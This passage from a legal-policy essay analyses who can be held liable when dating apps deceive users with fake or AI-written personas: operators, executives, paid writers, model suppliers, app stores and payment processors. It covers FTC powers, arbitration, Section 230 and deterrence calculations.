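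For coin sales, the FTC can use a slower procedure. It must bring a case before its own administrative law judge, win an order telling the operator to stop, defend that order if the operator appeals, and then ask a federal court for refunds. By that time the operator may have spent the money. The FTC must start the case within three years of the violation and ask for refunds within one year of the final order. It must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Charging men to write to a woman who doesn't exist should meet that test.

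Politicians disagree about how much the ruling has cost consumers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*, a press release from April 2026, says refunds fell from $11.2 billion in the five years before the ruling to $2 billion in the five years after. In the committee's *Cruz Lauds Success at FTC, Calls for Consent Decree Reform*, the Republican chairman credits the agency with returning more than $3.2 billion in a single year. These figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, but one may count money that has reached consumers and the other money that companies have agreed to pay.

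The remedy is less disputed. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accepts that the Supreme Court read the statute correctly and says Congress can fix the problem by passing a new law. Senator Maria Cantwell's bill would do that, as would a House bill described by Rep. Schakowsky's office.

State attorneys general can seek money under their own laws, so they never depended on Section 13(b). Thirteen states and the District of Columbia received half of Ashley Madison's payment this way, and New York can now seek $15,000 a day from an operator that hides from users that their companion is an AI.

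### Arbitration

Users can sue for themselves, but many have accepted terms that require them to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. Few people will do that over a $30 subscription. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law generally overrides state rules that would allow class actions despite such terms. Ashley Madison's owner asked for individual arbitration, and its customers settled partly because the court might have granted it.

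A user usually can't get back into court by arguing that a fake message tricked him into accepting the terms, because an arbitrator decides whether fraud produced the contract as a whole. A judge decides only challenges to the arbitration clause itself.

A user has a better chance of avoiding arbitration if the site hid its terms behind a link he had no reason to open, since courts enforce online terms only against people who had reasonable notice of them. The page where an operator hid its admission about fake profiles may also contain its arbitration clause.

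A fixed sum such as the $1,000 in California's companion law also makes an individual claim worth bringing. If thousands of users file at once, the operator's share of the arbitrators' fees can become a serious cost. These clauses don't bind the FTC or the states, which never agreed to them.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

An operator sued over its AI personas might argue that the messages came from the model's supplier, and therefore from "another information content provider". The argument is weak because two companies can be responsible for the same message, and the operator invented the persona, wrote its instructions and sent its messages from an account the operator controlled.

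Lawyers disagree more about the supplier. The simplest argument against Section 230 protection, published in the magazine Reason, is that the chatbot is the speaker, so its company cannot blame somebody else. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 can extend to generative AI. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation software as a passive carrier of users' posts. But that case was about what counts as aiding terrorists, not about Section 230, and Twitter's software passed on posts that people had already written, while a language model writes new sentences.

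Recent rulings lean against protection under Section 230. In *Bouck*, from March 2026, a federal court in California refused at an early stage to apply Section 230 to advertisements that a platform's own AI tools had allegedly helped to make. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) concludes that platforms may lose the defence for such advertisements if other courts agree. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, add that the platform's role also affects what a plaintiff must prove under the Lanham Act, a federal law on false advertising. A plaintiff who accuses a platform of assisting an advertiser must prove that the platform knew about the false advertising, but if the platform counts as the advertisement's creator, the plaintiff need only show that the platform's tool generated the advertisement.

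The judge in *Bouck* assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what the platform did. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a growing reluctance to apply the statute to generative AI "at least at the motion to dismiss stage". The outcome can also depend on how a plaintiff frames the claim. According to Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, claims that treat a service as a publisher still face strong Section 230 defences, while claims about its design or safety features can sometimes proceed.

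Congress could settle the matter. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill that would deny AI companies immunity for what their systems generate, and that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's words, left the Section 230 question open. Megan Garcia sued the owner of Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability, the company did not invoke Section 230 and relied mainly on the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She let most claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product and that its makers had broken Florida's law on deceptive practices. The parties agreed to settle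 in January 2026, so the case never went to trial and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

A man who lost money on a dating app could use only some of these arguments. Product liability mainly compensates people for physical injury, not for money wasted on coins. The deceptive-practices claim fits his case better, and Conway's doubt about whether a model's output is speech would make it harder for an operator to use the First Amendment as a defence.

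### Executives

An operator's owners can close one company and open another, so the FTC often sues them personally. Courts generally apply a test of control and knowledge, as a federal appeals court did in *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a telemarketing case. A judge can order an executive to stop if he took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. To make him pay, the FTC must also show that he knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected it and avoided finding out. The FTC doesn't have to prove that he meant to cheat anyone.

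Control is usually easy to show in a small company. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) concerned Air AI, an Arizona business that sold coaching and AI sales software to entrepreneurs. The agency alleged that three principals had directed or taken part in the deception, and that two of them could sign for the bank accounts of all six companies involved.

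It also alleged that the companies formed a "common enterprise", which would make each liable for what the others did. They shared an address and staff, and had moved more than $23.6 million among their accounts. The same theory could help against dating networks in which one company finds the customers, another hires the writers and a third takes the payment, but only if investigators can show the companies operated as one. Air AI settled, so no court ruled on either allegation.

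Knowledge is harder to prove without internal records. Ashley Madison's leaked emails would probably have been enough to prove it against its chief executive, Noel Biderman. In the Sendit case, the government can point to Hunter Rice's promise to Apple that real people would send all the messages. If he made that promise, he would have difficulty denying that he knew about the problem. NGL's two founders and JDI's William Thomas settled alongside their companies.

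The *AMG* ruling also applies when the FTC sues an executive, so the agency still needs ROSCA, another rule or the slow procedure to obtain refunds from him.

### Paid writers

The FTC could apply the same test to a paid writer, because a freelancer who tells a customer she is a lonely nurse in his town, knowing this is false, takes part directly in the deception. The nearest precedent is the Lovoo case, which ended without a verdict. German police suspected employees as well as managers in that case. The fans who objected to OnlyFans chatters sued the agencies rather than the chatters themselves.

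Suing writers would seldom be worth the trouble. They earn little, some took the job believing it was customer service, and those in scam compounds may themselves be victims of trafficking. They are much more useful as witnesses. A writer who kept his instructions and quotas can show what the managers wanted, and that evidence of knowledge is necessary in a case against an executive.

### The supplier of the language model

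The argument for holding a supplier liable starts with how much it contributes and how much it can see. Claude wrote the messages for the dating studio's personas, and Anthropic was paid for that use, at least indirectly through resellers. Anthropic could also compare accounts, which no user could do, and the studio's order never to admit that the messages were automated was a warning sign.

On the other hand, the exchanges did not reveal the studio's false advertising, and an honest companion app can send almost identical instructions. Holding the supplier liable for every dishonest customer would push it to refuse all companion apps or to read many private conversations.

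The FTC has tried and abandoned a broad theory of supplier liability. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this gave others the means to deceive, since some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. In December 2025, after a change of leadership, the commission voted 2–0 to cancel the order, with Rytr's consent.

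The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the complaint had never described a violation. It lists three situations in which a supplier may be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

- It supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

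The complaint fitted none of them, because it did not allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of one. The order also repeats a warning from Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, that the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters would be equally liable under the agency's original theory.

A case over dating personas would be stronger than the one against Rytr. Anthropic itself counted the people who had talked to a persona, so it is clear that the text reached consumers. A plaintiff could also argue that the messages were deceptive marketing, written by the supplier's model to make men buy coins. But a general-purpose model has many honest uses, and the commission would probably say that the studio made the deceptive material with somebody else's tool, as it said of Rytr's customers. The most promising route is therefore to argue that the supplier knew about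 the deception.

The order cites *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a trademark owner knew from complaints that its licensees were using the name to mislead buyers. A supplier that kept serving the studio after tracing the apps would be in much the same position. Anthropic banned the accounts instead. On the public evidence, a claim that the company had reason to know earlier would be difficult but not absurd.

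A supplier that looks for abuse learns things that could make it liable, so a standard that requires actual knowledge gives suppliers a reason not to look. Adding "reason to know" to the standard reduces this problem, provided courts count obvious warning signs against a company that ignored them.

*Garcia* offers another way to hold a model's supplier liable. Judge Conway let claims proceed that Google was liable as the maker of a component in Character.AI and for helping its business partner distribute a defective product. The plaintiff had alleged that the two companies worked closely together and that Google helped build its technology into the app. A studio that buys access to a model through resellers and throwaway accounts has no such relationship with the supplier.

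The cancellation of the Rytr order shows how the current commission will use its discretion, but it does not bind a court, a state attorney general or a later commission.

### The app store

Apple and Google distribute dating apps, review them and take a share of what users spend inside them. A store has a good Section 230 defence for hosting an app and displaying its description, because the developer supplied both. The defence is weaker if the store helped to create what was unlawful. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, by Goldman (2026), includes a case about EZ Lynk, a kind of app store for software that changes how a vehicle runs. The US government accused EZ Lynk of helping drivers defeat their vehicles' emissions controls. In August 2025 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, because the government had plausibly alleged that EZ Lynk worked with the people who wrote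 the unlawful software.

A store that only approved a dating app has done much less than that, and the operators of GTG-15001 had disguised their app. Apple had more warning about Sendit, which it threatened to remove in 2022 after complaints. Apple could answer that it was deceived too, because Rice had promised to stop the fakes.

Suing an app store over the sale of coins is more promising than suing it over the app's listing. In 2022 a federal judge in California held, in lawsuits over casino-style games, that Section 230 protected Apple for hosting the games but not for processing payments inside them. Other courts need not follow that ruling. Even if a store lost its Section 230 defence, a dating user would still have to show that it had broken some law by taking his money. His case would be much stronger if the store had kept selling an app's coins after learning that the app's members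 were invented.

### The payment processor

The FTC has taken its strongest action against payment processors, the companies that give merchants access to the credit-card networks. In June 2025, the FTC (2025) announced that the British processor Paddle had agreed to pay $5 million over tech-support schemes that frightened people with fake virus alerts. Paddle acted as the "merchant of record", meaning it used its own accounts to take card payments for many unrelated businesses. According to the FTC, this let foreign schemes reach American customers and avoid detection by banks and card networks.

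The agency accused Paddle of violating the FTC Act, the Telemarketing Sales Rule and ROSCA. The ROSCA claim rested partly on Paddle's own conduct, because it had charged customers for renewing subscriptions without clearly disclosing the terms. A dating operator that uses a merchant of record may therefore give the FTC a second defendant that it can find and that has money to pay.

In September 2026 Nuvei, a Canadian payment processor, agreed to pay $4.85 million over some of the same schemes. The FTC alleged that it had processed more than $30 million for one of them, Reimage, between 2017 and 2023. Ferguson and Meador (2026), writing about the case in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, would hold a processor liable if it knows, should know or consciously avoids knowing that a merchant is cheating people. Nuvei's staff had allegedly described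 Reimage as "very bad" but kept its business.

The commissioners rejected strict liability, under which a processor would pay for every dishonest client, however carefully it had checked. They argued that some frauds will get past any check, so processors would respond by turning away honest start-ups. A similar argument supports sparing a language-model supplier that acted in good faith. But card networks require processors to investigate merchants before accepting them and to monitor them afterwards, so a processor has less excuse than a model supplier for not knowing about a client's fraud.

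The chargeback rate, the proportion of payments that customers dispute, is one of the usual warning signs for payment processors, but it works badly for fake dating profiles. A man who thinks a woman has lost interest in him has no reason to dispute the charge, so a dating site can deceive nearly all its customers and still have a low chargeback rate. Complaints from the few who discovered the truth, or terms of service that admit to fictional profiles, would be better evidence that the processor should have known about the deception.

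### Who is worth suing

The strongest legal claim is often against the party least likely to pay.

| Party | What a plaintiff must usually show | Nearest precedent | Chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | It sent or controlled deceptive messages | JDI Dating, Ashley Madison | Poor if it is abroad or has spent the money |
| Executive | Control, plus knowledge if he is to pay | *Amy Travel* | Depends on personal assets |
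| Paid writer | Knowing participation | Lovoo, with no verdict | Very poor |
| Model supplier | Knowledge or reason to know | *Waltham Watch*; Rytr points the other way | Good |
| App store | A real part in the unlawful conduct | EZ Lynk | Very good |
| Payment processor | It knew, should have known or avoided knowing | Paddle, Nuvei | Good |

Ferguson and Meador concede that civil cases do little to deter foreign scammers who already ignore criminal law, and they give this as a reason to pursue the processors that serve them. The same reasoning would apply to a dating studio in China.

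### What a penalty has to cost

A penalty deters an operator that thinks only about money if

*chance of being caught × sum actually collected > gain from the deception*

The FTC alleged that Air AI took roughly $19 million from its customers. In March 2026 the business agreed to an $18 million judgment, but its operators had to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest, the FTC announced. They had 60 days to pay, and the suspension of the remainder depended on their sworn financial disclosures, according to Digital Policy Alert.

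Suppose the owners of a similar business expect a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If a court could collect the full $18 million, the expected penalty would be $1.8 million. That is slightly less than a tenth of what Air AI took in, so it would deter the owners only if their profit was less than about a tenth of their revenue. If the court could collect only $50,000, the expected penalty would be $5,000, and even owners certain of being caught would lose only about a quarter of one per cent of their revenue.

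This makes the fraud look more attractive than it was. The $19 million was customers' alleged loss, not the owners' profit, and if the owners could not pay, they may not have had much of it left. They also had legal costs, and the order bans them from selling business opportunities. Still, the next operator can learn very little from the $18 million in the headline about what it would have to pay.

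A law can instead let each deceived user claim a fixed sum. Suppose the 25,000 people who talked to the dating studio's personas spent an average of $2 each, the figure from the earlier invented example, for a total of $50,000. Suppose too that each user could claim $1,000 for one violation, as in California's SB 243. The actual law helps only Californians injured by a violation, so the table also shows the result if 12 per cent of users qualified, which is roughly the state's share of the American population. The last two rows assume that a court could collect only about 0.28 per cent of the judgment, the same fraction as in Air AI's case.

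| Who can claim | Judgment | Collected | Chance of being caught needed to cancel a $50,000 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 users | $25 million | $25 million | 0.2% |
| 3,000 users in California | $3 million | $3 million | 1.7% |
| All 25,000 users | $25 million | $69,400 | 72% |
| 3,000 users in California | $3 million | $8,300 | Impossible |

Liability of $1,000 per user is a very strong deterrent if a court can collect it in full. The operator earns $2 from each user and would owe 500 times as much, so a 1-in-500 chance of being caught is enough to cancel its expected profit, however many users it has. At the collection rate in the Air AI case, nearly all of this deterrent effect disappears.

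The table's figures also hold only if everyone entitled to money gets it. In the Ashley Madison settlement, fewer than two in every thousand paying American customers had applied 11 weeks before the deadline. If two in every thousand of the 25,000 users claimed $1,000 each, the total would be $50,000, which would cancel the gain only if the studio were certain to be caught. This problem doesn't arise when a public prosecutor can seek a penalty for every user, or when a class action pays people without making them apply.

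Companies with assets are easier to deter. Nuvei processed $30 million for Reimage. If it kept 5 per cent, a plausible fee assumed here for illustration, it earned $1.5 million from that client and paid more than three times as much to settle. The comparison is rough because the settlement also covered other clients.

The best chance of collecting from a studio with no known address is before it receives the money. App stores and payment processors usually hold customers' payments for days or weeks before passing them on. A court order freezing those payments as soon as investigators identify the apps could recover more money than a much larger judgment two years later.
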